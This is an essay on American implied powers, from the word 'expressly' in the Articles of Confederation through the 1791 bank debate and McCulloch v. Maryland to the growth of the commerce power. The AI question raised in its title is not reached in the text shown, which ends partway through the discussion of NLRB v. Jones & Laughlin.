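# Implied powers: how limited grants of government authority expand, and whether an AI would read a protective duty the same way

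## What it means to list a government's powers

An implied power is one that a constitution does not name but that a government exercises because it helps carry out a power the constitution does name. Disputes over implied powers arise where a constitution grants a government a list of powers and withholds all others. The United States is the main example. Its Constitution, which the states ratified in 1788, set a federal government over the existing states and, in Article I, Section 8, listed what Congress, the federal legislature, may do. Each item on the list is an enumerated power, meaning one the Constitution names expressly.

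The Constitution lists powers of Congress that range in importance from taxing, borrowing money, declaring war and regulating commerce "among the several States" to establishing post offices. Yet the list omits many powers that almost anyone would expect a national legislature to have. *Necessary and Proper Clause*, a joint essay by Lawson and Siegel, two law professors who disagree about how far federal power reaches, gives three examples. The Constitution refers to federal departments and officers, but no clause expressly lets Congress create them. Congress may punish counterfeiting and piracy, but the text contains no general power to punish people who break federal law. Several clauses concern public money, but none mentions a bank or a corporation.

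### The word "expressly"

The men who drafted this list had lived under a stricter one. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, bound the thirteen states together from March 1781 until 1789. Under Article II, as transcribed in the National Archives' *Articles of Confederation*, each state kept "every Power, Jurisdiction and right" not "expressly delegated to the United States". Article IX listed what Congress could do: decide on war and peace, make treaties, regulate the value of coin, run the post between states, and borrow. Congress could not tax. It could work out what each state owed the common treasury, but the state legislatures had to levy the money.

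The word "expressly" in the Articles worked badly as a limit. Madison, defending the new Constitution in *Federalist, no. 44* (January 1788), argued that the word either stripped the government of any real authority, if read strictly, or restricted nothing, if read loosely. He added that Congress could not carry out a single important power under the Articles without some resort to implication. The Supreme Court justice Joseph Story wrote in his 1833 *Commentaries on the Constitution* that the restriction crippled Congress, and that necessity often drove it "to usurp powers, which they did not constitutionally possess". Both men were making a case for national power, so their history is partly advocacy, but the practice of the 1780s supports it to some extent. Mikhail (2014), in *Implied Powers and the Necessary and Proper Clause*, describes how leading nationalists justified a national bank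 and other measures by appeal to implied and inherent powers, though the Articles seemed to rule such powers out.

In August 1789, while the first Congress was drafting the amendments that became the Bill of Rights, some members tried to bring back the word "expressly". According to the House of Representatives' *Amendments to the Constitution*, the record of that debate, Representative Tucker moved to reserve to the states all powers not "expressly" delegated. Madison objected that no one could confine a government to express powers "unless the Constitution descended to recount every minutia". Tucker replied that he read the word less narrowly, and would count a power as expressly given if it fell clearly within an accurate definition of the general power. This nearly conceded Madison's point, since it allowed some powers that the Constitution did not name. Tucker's motion failed, and three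 days later Elbridge Gerry made the same proposal and lost by 32 votes to 17.

The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people the "powers not delegated to the United States by the Constitution", provided the Constitution does not forbid them to the states. Story read it as affirming what was already true, that the Constitution withholds any power it does not confer, and that the amendment leaves powers conferred by implication intact. *Original Meaning of an Omission* recounts that in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall relied on the absence of the word "expressly" before "delegated". The omission is good evidence that some implied powers exist, but it does not help decide which ones.

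### The Necessary and Proper Clause

Most implied powers now rest on the Necessary and Proper Clause, which closes Section 8. It lets Congress "make all Laws which shall be necessary and proper for carrying into Execution" three groups of powers: "the foregoing Powers", which are those Section 8 has just listed; "all other Powers vested by this Constitution in the Government of the United States"; and those vested "in any Department or Officer thereof".

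The opening words give Congress the choice of means, including those by which the other branches work. Congress uses this authority to decide how many departments the executive has and how many justices sit on the Supreme Court.

"Necessary" describes the link between a law and the power it serves. Readers have disagreed since the 1790s about whether the law must be indispensable to that power, merely useful to it, or something in between. "Proper" has drawn less debate. As Lawson and Siegel note, Patrick Henry, James Monroe and Daniel Webster all thought it added nothing to "necessary", and the Supreme Court did not rely on it in any significant way until 1997.

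The clause authorizes laws only "for carrying into Execution" other federal powers, so anyone defending a law under it has to identify the power that the law serves. It isn't always clear what counts as serving a power. For the treaty power, the usual assumption is that Congress may pass laws that put a treaty's terms into effect at home, because such laws make the power more effective. In recent years three justices have taken the narrower view that carrying the treaty power into execution means paying for the things that make it possible to negotiate and ratify a treaty, such as ambassadors, travel, pens and ink.

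Mikhail offers a more ambitious reading of the reference to powers vested in "the Government of the United States." He argues from the drafting committee's papers that one of its members, James Wilson of Pennsylvania, wrote this part of the clause himself. Wilson had spent the decade defending implied national powers. Mikhail reasons that Congress has its own list of powers and the departments and officers have theirs, so unless the words are redundant, the government as a whole must hold further powers that appear on no list. He concludes that Wilson meant to prevent readers from inferring that the listed powers were the only ones.

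In public, Wilson described the clause more narrowly. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Necessary and Proper Clause*, he told the Pennsylvania ratifying convention that it meant only that the powers already given would be effectually carried out, and Madison told Virginia's convention that it "only extended to the enumerated powers". Both were seeking votes from doubtful delegates and had reason to make the clause sound limited. Mikhail calls his answers provisional and leaves open how they fit with Wilson's public statements. His redundancy argument is strong as a reading of the text, but the convention speeches seem to be better evidence of what the ratifiers thought they were accepting.

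### Enumerated, implied and inherent powers

The Constitution enumerates the power to establish post offices. This implies a power to create the office of postmaster, which no clause mentions, because a post office is of little use without someone to run it. The Constitutional Convention took this sort of inference for granted. When Madison moved to let Congress expressly "establish all offices", his colleagues replied that the addition was unnecessary and, as the Heritage Foundation records, voted it down nine to two.

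An inherent power, by contrast, is one that people attribute to a government or an office by its nature, without any grant. The usual American example is the power to exclude and deport foreigners, which the Constitution does not list. In the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court treated this power as belonging to any sovereign nation. Justia's *Enumerated, Implied, Resulting, and Inherent Powers* puts it among several powers that the Court has upheld on grounds that fit poorly with the idea that the Constitution's list limits the government. The boldest statement came in 1936, in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.*, where Justice George Sutherland confined the doctrine of enumerated powers largely to domestic affairs. Scholars and judges have disputed that opinion ever since, and the Court has narrowed it without repudiating it.

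Anyone who claims an implied power must name the enumerated power behind it, so critics can ask whether the two are closely enough connected. Critics can't test a claim of inherent power this way, because it doesn't rest on an enumerated power.

Some powers do not fit neatly into these categories. In 1828 Marshall reasoned that a government able to make war and treaties must be able to acquire territory, and that the right to govern the territory followed as "the inevitable consequence". Story called these "resulting" powers because they come more from the national powers as a whole and the nature of political society than from any one listed power. Partly for this reason, Primus (2014) suggests in *The Limits of Enumeration* that lawyers who speak of "enumerated" powers often mean "delegated" powers (the Tenth Amendment's word), a larger set that includes powers the Constitution grants by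 implication.

### Two kinds of limit, and the police power

Primus also distinguishes between internal and external limits on Congress. Congress can use its power to govern the District of Columbia to write a fire code for the District, but it cannot use the same power to write one for Delaware. This limit is internal because the grant itself covers only the District, so no separate rule is needed. An external limit is a separate prohibition that applies even to acts within the grant. For example, the power to govern the District includes holding elections there, but the Fifteenth Amendment forbids Congress to hold one for white voters only. Before the states ratified that amendment in 1870, Congress could have done so.

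A federal law must fall within the powers granted to Congress and must also respect individual rights, so a finding that it violates no one's rights does not show that Congress had power to pass it. Arguments about implied powers are nearly always about the first requirement, which sets the internal limits on Congress. Elections, the two chambers of Congress and the president's veto also make federal laws harder to pass, but they do not bar Congress from legislating on any subject.

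The largest internal limit on Congress is that it lacks the general authority each state has to regulate for health, safety, morals and welfare, which lawyers call the police power. A state legislature can punish street crime, run schools or zone land without finding permission in the federal Constitution, as long as neither that Constitution nor the state's own forbids it.

On the standard account, Congress lacks a general police power because no clause confers one and because listing particular powers would be odd if one did. *The Sum of All Delegated Power* (2014), a reply to Primus, adds that the people who ratified the Constitution already had state constitutions that conferred legislative power in general terms. They would therefore have understood a list of particular powers to mean that they were handing over some powers and keeping the rest. Madison encouraged that reading when he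 called the federal powers "few and defined". Congress does legislate much as a state would within the District of Columbia, but only because one of the listed powers grants it general authority there. Primus denies that the enumerated powers must add up to less than a police power.

Courts in the United States enforce the list of powers: a person affected by a federal law can argue that Congress had no power to enact it, and judges who agree will refuse to apply it. On April 10, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled against a ban on distilling spirits at home, as Husch Blackwell's *Home Distilling in the United States* reports. Eleven days later, another appeals court upheld the ban. In its *McNutt cert petition* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice asks the Supreme Court to settle whether the ban is necessary and proper to the power to tax. Madison had expected the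 courts and the executive to be the first check on a Congress that misread the Necessary and Proper Clause. As a last resort he relied on voters, whom he expected state governments to alert quickly.

### Ends without means

Section 8 mostly names ends, or broad fields of action, and leaves open how Congress is to pursue them. Madison thought no drafter could have listed every permitted means. The list would have required "a complete digest of laws on every subject" that also provided for every future change, because the right means vary with circumstances even when the end stays the same. A list of forbidden means would have been just as impossible to complete, and worse because any means the drafters forgot to forbid would have seemed to be granted. If the Constitution had said nothing about means, Congress would still have held the powers by implication. Madison considered it an axiom of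 law and of reason that "wherever the end is required, the means are authorised".

The axiom has no obvious stopping point. An opponent of ratification who wrote as "Brutus" showed the danger with the power to tax. A state tax may make a federal one harder to collect, since both draw on the same taxpayers. Repealing the state tax would therefore help Congress carry out its taxing power, but a Congress that could repeal state taxes at will could starve the state governments of money. Alexander Hamilton replied in *Federalist*, no. 33, that the clause only lets Congress execute the powers already listed, so anyone who objects must find the fault in those powers. That reply works if "executing" a power covers a narrow band of measures. If it covers whatever would help, Congress could repeal state taxes as Brutus feared, and the list would exclude very little, because most of what happens in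 a country has some effect on its revenue, commerce or defence.

In private law, a smaller version of this problem was settled largely by custom. In his own section of the joint essay, the second part, Lawson gives the case of a man hired to manage a farm. By the late eighteenth century, the manager was presumed to have authority to lease the land to a tenant but not to sell it, however good the offer, unless the owner had allowed a sale in the document. Lawson thinks the Necessary and Proper Clause should work the same way, giving Congress the powers that customarily accompany its listed ones but none of greater importance. Siegel starts from purpose instead. He reads the clause broadly because the Convention had instructed its drafting committee that Congress should be able to act where the states were "separately incompetent".

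Custom can establish what a farm manager may do because many people had managed farms before him, but a national legislature of this kind was new. Even Lawson finds it a close question whether the power to charter a national bank was incidental to Congress's financial powers. In February 1791, Congress sent President George Washington a bill to charter one.

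## How "necessary" came to mean useful

Alexander Hamilton, Washington's Treasury secretary, devised the bill and modeled the bank on the Bank of England. The bank would be a corporation, with the federal government holding a fifth of the stock and private investors the rest. It would lend money and issue notes, which the government would accept for taxes. According to Constituting America's *The Role Of Congress In Creation & Constitutionality Of The National Bank*, the Senate passed the bill easily on January 20, 1791. James Madison, who had defended implied powers as an axiom three years earlier, was the bill's chief opponent in the House.

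### Madison's chain

Madison spoke on February 2. He first argued that several banks around the country would do more good than one, then denied that Congress could charter a bank at all. In his *Speech in Congress Opposing the National Bank*, he recalled that the Constitutional Convention had considered and rejected a power to grant charters of incorporation. The Constitution, he argued, was "a grant of particular powers only", and an interpretation that destroyed that characteristic could not be right.

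The bank's supporters relied heavily on the power to borrow, since the government expected loans from the bank. Madison answered that the bill "does not borrow a shilling". To him, borrowing meant taking money from people who are able and willing to lend it. The supporters were reading the power to borrow as including a power to create lenders, and Madison thought they might as well say it included a power to force unwilling people to lend.

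He then considered what else this reasoning would allow. Private capital was the main source of loans to the British government, so anything that helped Americans build up capital would help Congress borrow. By that logic, Congress could charter manufacturing companies and grant monopolies in every domestic industry. The power to tax would expand in the same way, because people's ability to pay taxes depends on the prosperity of farming, manufacturing and trade. Congress could therefore subsidize and regulate all three.

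Madison set out the argument for the bank as a series of steps. In his account, the bank's supporters start with borrowing as the end and infer the accumulation of capital as a means. They then treat accumulation as an end and infer a bank, and treat the bank as an end and infer a corporate charter, a monopoly and even capital punishment. "If implications, thus remote and thus multiplied, can be linked together," he warned, they would form a chain reaching "every object of legislation". Each step looks reasonable next to the one before it, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the last step, a death penalty, with the first, a power to borrow money.

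Madison also considered how important the inferred power was, because the drafters were less likely to leave a great power to inference than a small one. A power to declare war implies a power to raise armies far more plainly than a power to borrow implies a power to charter a bank. Yet the Constitution lists the power to raise armies separately, and also lists the power to make rules for them. Madison admitted that the drafters had not chosen every insertion and omission systematically, which weakens the point, but he thought the pattern was clear enough. A bank charter would create a legal person able to hold land, make bylaws and enjoy a monopoly. He called the power to grant one "a distinct, an independent and substantive prerogative", which Congress could hold only if the Constitution named it, even if it took few steps to infer it from a listed power.

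According to *Financial History* (2015), one of his opponents, Elias Boudinot of New Jersey, replied by reading Madison's own *Federalist* essay aloud to the House, including the axiom about ends and means. The essay is compatible with Madison's argument against the bill, since one can accept that a power to pursue an end includes the means and still deny that each means becomes a new end. But Madison had put no such restriction in the essay. The House passed the bill by almost two to one.

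### Jefferson's test and Hamilton's reply

Before deciding whether to sign, Washington consulted his cabinet. Attorney General Edmund Randolph and Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson told him that the bill was unconstitutional. Washington also had Madison draft a veto message in case he needed one.

Jefferson's *Opinion on the Constitutionality of the Bill for Establishing a National Bank*, dated February 15, first rejects the claim, made by some of the bank's supporters, that the words "general welfare" in the taxing clause gave Congress a separate power. Jefferson read the phrase as stating what taxes are for. If it let Congress do anything that would benefit the Union, he argued, listing Congress's other powers would be useless. Madison had already told the House that a loose reading of the same phrase would let Congress install religious teachers in every parish and pay them from the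 Treasury.

Jefferson held that the Necessary and Proper Clause covers only "those means without which the grant of the power would be nugatory", meaning worthless, and not means that are merely convenient. His reason was close to Madison's. The list of granted powers is so long that a clever person could present any unlisted power as convenient for a listed one, and the list would then limit nothing. But Madison judged an inferred power by how remote and how important it was, while Jefferson required strict necessity at every step.

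Jefferson applied this test to the bank's practical benefits. Its supporters said it would save the government from carting tax money between the states and the Treasury. Jefferson replied that the Treasury could pay interest and salaries in each state by written orders on the local tax collector, and that merchants' bills of exchange could move much of the rest. He believed a bank in Philadelphia already provided a similar service. He accepted that a national bank might be slightly more convenient, but thought the government could manage without it. He also objected that the charter would override state laws on inheritance, monopolies and landholding by foreigners and corporations, which only "a necessity invincible by any other means" could justify. Even so, he closed by advising Washington to defer to Congress if the arguments seemed evenly balanced.

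Hamilton read both hostile opinions and answered them on February 23. His *Opinion on the Constitutionality of an Act to Establish a Bank* started from the premise that every power of government is sovereign within its own field. Each power therefore includes, he argued, a right to use any means "fairly applicable" to its ends, unless the Constitution forbids them or they are immoral or contrary to the purposes of political society. He then attacked Jefferson's reading of "necessary" on several grounds.

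Hamilton argued first from language. In ordinary speech, he wrote, "necessary" often means "no more than needful, requisite, incidental, useful, or conducive to". He said Jefferson was reading the clause as if it contained the word "absolutely". Hamilton then argued from practice. Congress had already passed a law on lighthouses, buoys and public piers, which had to rest on the power to regulate trade. That power would not be worthless without lighthouses, so the law would fail Jefferson's test.

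Hamilton's best objection was that Jefferson's argument made Congress's power unstable. Jefferson had relied on state banks that existed in 1791 but might be gone the next year. If the power to charter a national bank depended on them, Congress would gain the power when they failed and lose it when they reopened. Hamilton accepted that circumstances determine whether a measure is wise, but denied that they determine whether Congress has the right to adopt it.

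Hamilton proposed a test with three conditions in place of Jefferson's. The end must fall clearly within a listed power, the measure must have "an obvious relation to that end", and no provision of the Constitution may forbid the measure. He added that a weaker relation could be enough if the measure did not infringe an existing right of a state or an individual.

Hamilton thought the bank met these conditions in several ways. To collect taxes, Congress has to decide what it will accept as payment. It had chosen gold and silver, but it could equally have chosen notes that federal officers issued against a fund of coin. Such a fund is already a simple bank. If Congress then vested the fund in those officers and their successors, to reassure the public that the government would not seize it, the result would be a corporation. On borrowing, he described a country that faces a sudden war and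 cannot wait for taxes to come in. He also cited a current case, in which the government was preparing an expedition against Native Americans but would not begin collecting the only tax available to pay for it until July. He thought Congress could use incorporation as a company does, to do its business more safely, and he did not consider granting a charter a great independent power.

Applying the three tests to other measures shows more clearly how they differ. The entries below follow from what each man wrote, though none of them discussed every case.

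| Measure | Jefferson | Madison | Hamilton |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national bank | No: the government can manage without it | No: too remote from borrowing, and too important to imply | Yes: it plainly helps with taxes and loans |
| Lighthouses | No, if one applies his test strictly | Probably yes: they serve shipping directly | Yes: they plainly relate to trade |
| A corporation to police Philadelphia | No | No | No: city policing is not a federal object |
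| A manufacturing monopoly, to enrich future lenders | No | No: this is the chain he warned against | Unclear: it depends on what counts as "obvious" |

The last row shows the weak point in Hamilton's reply. To the charge that his doctrine would extend federal power to everything the states legislate on, he answered that people could say this of any implied power, and that his test still tied each measure to a listed end. The test gives some protection against Madison's chain, because each measure must relate to the listed end itself, and that relation should become less obvious as the chain grows. But Hamilton never said how distant a measure could be from the listed end and still pass.

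Washington signed the bill but left no record of whether he accepted Hamilton's reading of "necessary" (Calabresi, Kostial and Lawson, 2023, *What McCulloch v. Maryland Got Wrong*). Lawson is also the scholar who compares the clause to a farm manager's authority.

### From the first bank to the second

No one tested the first bank's constitutionality in court, but the Supreme Court adopted much of Hamilton's view in *United States v. Fisher* (1805), a case about a law that gave the government first claim on the assets of some insolvent debtors. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Congress may use any means that are "in fact conducive to" a granted power. He reasoned, more clearly than Hamilton had, that if several methods would work, an opponent could call each one unnecessary because the others were available, and Congress would be left with none.

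In 1811 the bank's charter ran out and Congress declined to renew it. Calabresi and colleagues report that 35 of the 39 members who spoke raised constitutional arguments, mostly against the bank. The War of 1812 then left the country's finances in trouble. In January 1815 Madison, now president, vetoed a new bank bill, but only on policy grounds. He said he was waiving the constitutional question because all three branches had repeatedly recognized such a bank and the nation seemed to agree. In 1816 he signed a bill creating a second bank.

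Madison changed his position less than it appears. He accepted the bank as settled practice but not the reasoning behind it, which he attacked again three years later.

### McCulloch v. Maryland, premise by premise

Maryland taxed the Baltimore branch of the second bank, and the branch's cashier, James McCulloch, refused to pay. Six leading lawyers argued the case before the Supreme Court over nine days in 1819. The Court ruled unanimously that Congress could charter the bank and that Maryland could not tax it. Marshall wrote the opinion, and his argument that Congress could charter the bank has several separable premises.

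Marshall began with the nature of the document, writing that "we must never forget, that it is a constitution we are expounding". In a newspaper essay that year he repeated the point Madison had made in the *Federalist*, that no constitution can list every means. People who gave Congress powers on which the nation's welfare depends must have wanted it to use them well, which requires room to learn from experience. Maryland's lawyer Walter Jones had argued that the Constitution names the most important means as well as the ends. It does list the power to raise armies separately from the power to declare war, which supports him. Marshall's premise shows that the drafters left some means unlisted, but not that they would have left out one as large as a bank.

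Marshall next wrote that "necessary", in common use and in good authors, frequently means only that one thing is "convenient, or useful, or essential to another". Hamilton had made the same claim in 1791 in slightly different words. Jones had offered the Court the opposite definition, "indispensably requisite". Marshall's list is odd because "essential" is much stronger than "convenient", and he never explained which of the three the clause requires.

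Marshall found more support in Article I, Section 10, which bars the states from taxing imports or exports without the consent of Congress, except where this is "absolutely necessary" for carrying out their inspection laws. If "necessary" already meant indispensable, "absolutely" would add nothing. Calabresi and colleagues object that adding "absolutely" to "necessary" in one place does not prove that "necessary" alone has a weak meaning. The contrast suggests that "necessary" alone is weaker than "absolutely necessary", but it does not show how much weaker.

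Marshall's most practical argument came from criminal law. The Constitution lists a power to establish post offices. From this, Congress had inferred a power to carry the mail, and "from this implied power" a further power to punish people who rob it. Jefferson's test would rule out the punishment, because post offices could exist even if mail robbers went free. Marshall was defending the inference of one implied power from another, which Madison had warned about, but almost no one wanted to give up the power to punish mail robbers. The example counts only against the strictest reading of "necessary", however, because punishing mail robbers would pass any test that required a close and direct connection to the post.

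Marshall also relied on the word "proper". He thought that if "necessary" were as strict as Maryland said, it would be strange to follow it with a word that could only soften it. This argument works only if the two words have the same function, and Calabresi and colleagues think they do not.

Marshall also relied on the clause's position among the powers of Congress in Section 8, rather than the limits in Section 9, and on its wording, which purports to add a power. He thought it obvious that Congress would have had a choice of means even without the clause, so a clause written as a grant could hardly leave Congress with less choice. The weakness of this argument is how much choice he assumed Congress already had. Calabresi and colleagues argue, from the law of private agents, that an unlisted power normally had to be one that customarily went with the listed power. They add that "necessary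 and proper" was among the more restrictive phrases a drafter of the time could choose. Madison had raised a third possibility in the House in 1791, that the clause might neither enlarge nor reduce the powers of Congress but simply declare what the listed powers already implied.

Marshall drew his test from these premises. If the end is legitimate and within the scope of the Constitution, Congress may use all means that are appropriate and "plainly adapted to that end", provided the Constitution does not prohibit them and they "consist with the letter and spirit of the constitution". The wording is close to Hamilton's, with "plainly adapted" replacing "an obvious relation". The bank easily met this test because the people who had run the country's finances agreed that it was useful.

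Marshall then wrote that where a law is not prohibited and really does serve a federal object, judges who measured how necessary it was would "tread on legislative ground". He reserved a power to strike down laws that used a listed power as a pretext, but leaving Congress to judge the degree of necessity for itself was still a large concession. Calabresi and colleagues suggest that Marshall may have meant only that this bank was so useful that it would pass any test short of strict indispensability. On that reading, the decision did not depend on defining "necessary" as useful or on his remarks about convenience.

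### What the word meant at the time

Hamilton and Marshall both claimed that "necessary" could mean useful in ordinary English, and Calabresi and two colleagues tested that claim in a 2023 study. Some twenty years earlier, one of the three had searched a CD-ROM of founding-era documents and found no case where "necessary" meant convenient or useful, though he called that search unscientific. For the new study, they examined dictionaries of the period and then used corpus linguistics, which means searching a large body of texts to see how writers used a word. Their examples include American texts from 1770 to 1786 and British parliamentary debates from 1803 to 1819.

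Three corpus analyses each examined one step in Marshall's argument. The first compared "necessary" with the words the Court had treated as its synonyms. The second checked how often writers qualified it with words of degree, as in "very necessary" or "absolutely necessary". The third examined whether the phrase "necessary and proper" as a whole meant something weaker than "indispensable".

Contrary to Marshall, the authors conclude that people of the time understood "necessary" as considerably stronger than "convenient" or "useful", both in general writing and in discussions of the clause. They also found that writers did not often attach words of degree to it, although Marshall had said that they did. They call the case against his linguistic claim "simply overwhelming".

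Many of the study's sources support Jefferson's strict meaning, and the authors think it is closer to the truth than Hamilton's. But they doubt that it suits a clause about the unlisted powers of an agent, and they prefer Madison's later formula, which required "a definite connection between means and ends". They compare this formula to a test that the Supreme Court adopted in 1997 for laws enforcing the Fourteenth Amendment. Under that test, which several federal laws have failed, a law must be congruent with and proportional to the harm it addresses.

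The debates of 1791 also point to a middle meaning. Randolph opposed the bank, yet he defined necessary means as "the natural means of executing a power". Theodore Sedgwick, who supported it, spoke of "known and usual means" and denied that the clause allowed only indispensable laws. Elbridge Gerry told the House that the meaning of "necessary" varied with the subject. But other members insisted on the strict meaning, and some defenders of the bank argued that it was indispensable anyway. These speakers were arguing about this clause itself, so their words seem at least as useful as a count of how the public used "necessary".

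The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems to. Two of the authors reexamined leading cases on federal power, applying the stricter test and leaving the rest of the law as it was. They found only a few cases that might have come out differently, and lawyers already regard those as anomalies. The authors do not claim that the Court decided *McCulloch* wrongly. If they are right, Marshall misread "necessary", but his mistake explains only a little of the growth in federal power. Much would then depend on how broadly courts read the listed powers.

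### The reception of McCulloch

The opinion drew attacks within months. William Brockenbrough, a Virginia judge who wrote as "Amphictyon", revived the objection of "Brutus" that Congress could stop the states from collecting taxes that competed with its own. Another Virginia judge, Spencer Roane, attacked the opinion as "Hampden". In a letter to Roane in September 1819, Madison complained that Marshall had treated a measure's expediency and its constitutionality as "convertible terms". He wrote that people might never have ratified the Constitution if they had expected such a flexible rule. His "definite connection" formula comes from this letter, where he also wrote that a law should have "some obvious and precise affinity" with the power behind it. Hamilton had also used "obvious", so the difference between their tests was now largely the words "definite" and "precise".

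Marshall answered his critics in the newspapers, under pen names of his own, and denied that the decision enlarged the powers of Congress.

Marshall's reading did not bind later politicians, either. In July 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the bank's charter. He agreed that a national bank was in many respects "convenient for the Government and useful to the people", which on Marshall's definition should have been almost enough. But he denied that some of this bank's privileges, chiefly its monopoly, were necessary to its purpose. He argued that if Congress could charter one bank, it could charter two when two were necessary, but the Congress of 1816 had taken that choice away from its successors for twenty years, and the new bill would do so for another fifteen. Madison had objected to the first bank on similar grounds. Marshall had left room for such a veto, because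 when a court declines to judge how necessary a law is, that judgment falls to Congress and to the president, who decides whether to sign the bill. A year later Story complained that people still debated the bank's constitutionality "as if it were still new, and untried".

Schwartz argues in *Misreading McCulloch v. Maryland* (2015) that modern lawyers usually misjudge both the opinion and its influence by describing *McCulloch* as the decision that gave the national government its broad powers. By 1819 the bank was no longer very controversial, as majorities in Congress and all five presidential administrations had accepted it. The active disputes were over federal roads and canals, national control of the money supply, and the reach of the commerce power. The bank's lawyers and other nationalists had given Marshall arguments for a broad ruling on these questions, but he avoided all of them.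 He also did not give Congress the extreme deference that the bank's lawyers had asked for.

Schwartz also rejects the belief that *McCulloch* permanently established a broad view of federal power in the law. He notes that the opinion did not settle whether Congress could build and run roads, and that three years later, in 1822, President James Monroe vetoed a bill to put tollgates on the Cumberland Road, a federal highway. Calabresi and colleagues agree that the decision had little effect on American law for several decades. They report that Congress and later presidents mostly did not act on its broad view of national power until well after the Civil War. This probably explains part of the Court's silence, since judges had few occasions to apply the test while Congress passed few laws that depended on it.

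Once the test came into use, it could support either striking down a law or upholding it. During the Civil War, Congress required creditors to accept paper money. In *Hepburn v. Griswold* (1870), the Court refused to apply this rule to debts incurred before the law passed, partly because the rule was not "plainly adapted" to any listed power. The next year, with two new justices, the Court overruled that decision, also relying on *McCulloch*. Calabresi and colleagues write that the Court has never struck down a federal law for not being "necessary". *Hepburn* is arguably an exception, though it lasted little more than a year.

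The questions Marshall did not address in 1819 included the commerce power, although the attorney general had named it as one of the powers the bank served. He took it up five years later, in a dispute over steamboats.

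## How the power over interstate commerce grew

New York had given Robert Livingston and Robert Fulton the sole right to run steamboats in its waters, and Aaron Ogden held a license from their monopoly. Thomas Gibbons ran a rival boat between New Jersey and New York City under a federal license for coastal vessels. When Ogden won a state court order against him, Gibbons appealed to the Supreme Court. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce with other countries, with Indian tribes and "among the several States". In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), the Court had to decide whether this power covered navigation. If it did, the federal license would prevail over the state monopoly.

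Ogden's lawyers argued that commerce meant buying and selling. Chief Justice Marshall, ruling for Gibbons, answered that commerce was "something more" than traffic, that it was "intercourse", and that Americans had always understood the word to include navigation. He read "among" as "intermingled with", so Congress's power over a boat crossing a state line extended all the way to the dock.

Marshall also wrote that the clause leaves to a state those concerns that lie completely within it, do not affect other states, and do not require federal interference to carry out another federal power. A judge who stressed the first condition would ask where an activity took place, while one who stressed the second would ask whether it affected other states. As railroads and national companies tied the states' economies together, the second approach would increasingly favor Congress.

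Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) that Marshall had described the commerce power "with a breadth never yet exceeded" and had looked to politics rather than judges to restrain it. That description is fair to Marshall's language, but Gibbons's boat crossed a state line, so Marshall never had to decide how much a local activity must affect other states before Congress could regulate it.

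### The line between manufacture and commerce

Congress seldom used the commerce power before 1887, and most early cases under the clause concerned state laws. The Court had read the clause as barring states from burdening interstate trade even where Congress had passed no law, so a broad definition of commerce threatened the states' authority. In *Kidd v. Pearson* (1888), a distiller challenged an Iowa law that banned making liquor, even for sale in other states. If making goods for out-of-state sale had counted as interstate commerce, Iowa would have lost control of its distilleries, and no federal law would have replaced the state one. The Court upheld Iowa's law by holding that manufacture is not commerce.

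Seven years later the Court applied the same distinction to Congress. The federal government had sued under the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to undo purchases that gave one company about 98 percent of the country's sugar refining. In *United States v. E. C. Knight Co.* (1895), the Court refused because "commerce succeeds to manufacture, and is not a part of it". The company meant to sell its sugar across the country, but the majority feared that if an intention to sell were enough, Congress could also govern farming, mining and fishing.

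Jackson observed that judges of this period often started from some idea of what statehood implied instead of asking what was "necessary and proper" to the commerce power. *McCulloch* had used that test to uphold a bank as a means of taxing and borrowing, though the bank was neither a tax nor a loan. By the same reasoning, Congress could regulate sugar refining as a means of regulating commerce, even if refining was not itself commerce.

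The distinction was hard to maintain when goods were already moving. In *Swift & Co. v. United States* (1905), the Court let the government act against meatpackers who had agreed not to bid against each other for livestock. Each purchase took place in one stockyard, but the animals came from other states and the meat went on to others. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that commerce among the states was "not a technical legal conception, but a practical one".

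The *Shreveport Rate Cases* (1914) went further, because the regulated shipments never left Texas. Railroads there would carry goods 160 miles east from Dallas for 60 cents, but the same price covered only about 55 miles from Shreveport, Louisiana, into Texas. The local rates therefore shut Louisiana merchants out of Texas towns. The Court allowed federal regulators to override the local rates because those rates had a "close and substantial relation to interstate traffic". It thus read the power to regulate interstate trade as including a power over local trade that distorted it.

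The Court now had two lines of cases and used the word "direct" to sort them. Congress could regulate an activity if the Court called its effect on commerce direct, but not if the Court called the effect indirect. Jackson later complained that judges had sometimes used the word "for the purpose of stating, rather than of reaching, a result".

In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the Court used this line to strike down, by five votes to four, a federal law that barred from interstate shipment the products of factories that employed children under fourteen. On its face, the law regulated trade across state lines, and the Court had upheld similar bans on lottery tickets and impure food. But the majority reasoned that cotton cloth is harmless in itself and that the law's real aim was to control manufacture. Justice William Day's majority opinion reserved to the states the powers "not expressly delegated"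 to the national government, restoring the word "expressly", which the first Congress had twice refused to put in the Tenth Amendment.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court rejected federal rules on wages and hours in coal mines. Justice George Sutherland conceded that labor disputes in the mines could have a large effect on interstate trade, but held that whether an effect was direct depended "entirely upon the manner in which the effect has been brought about", not on its size. He reasoned that if one man mining a single ton of coal for sale in another state affects commerce only indirectly, the effect is still indirect when many men mine many tons.

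Schwartz argues in *McCulloch v. Maryland and the Incoherence of Enumerationism* (2021) that the Court would have upheld both laws if it had followed *McCulloch*. Sutherland had written that Congress cannot regulate anything that is not commerce. Schwartz calls this nonsensical in a system of implied powers, since an implied power by definition falls outside the listed power. The criticism fits *Carter Coal* well, because a miners' strike stops coal shipments. In *Hammer*, Congress hardly needed an implied power, since it had regulated the shipments themselves.

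### Steel and lumber

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbade employers to fire workers for joining a union. The steel company Jones & Laughlin fired several union members at its plant in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and argued that Congress could not regulate the plant because steelmaking was manufacture, not interstate commerce. The company owned ore mines in Michigan and Minnesota, ran its own ships and railroads, and sent about three-quarters of its product out of the state. In *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp.* (1937), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that a strike at the plant would immediately stop this traffic, so Congress could regulate labor relations there to prevent strikes.

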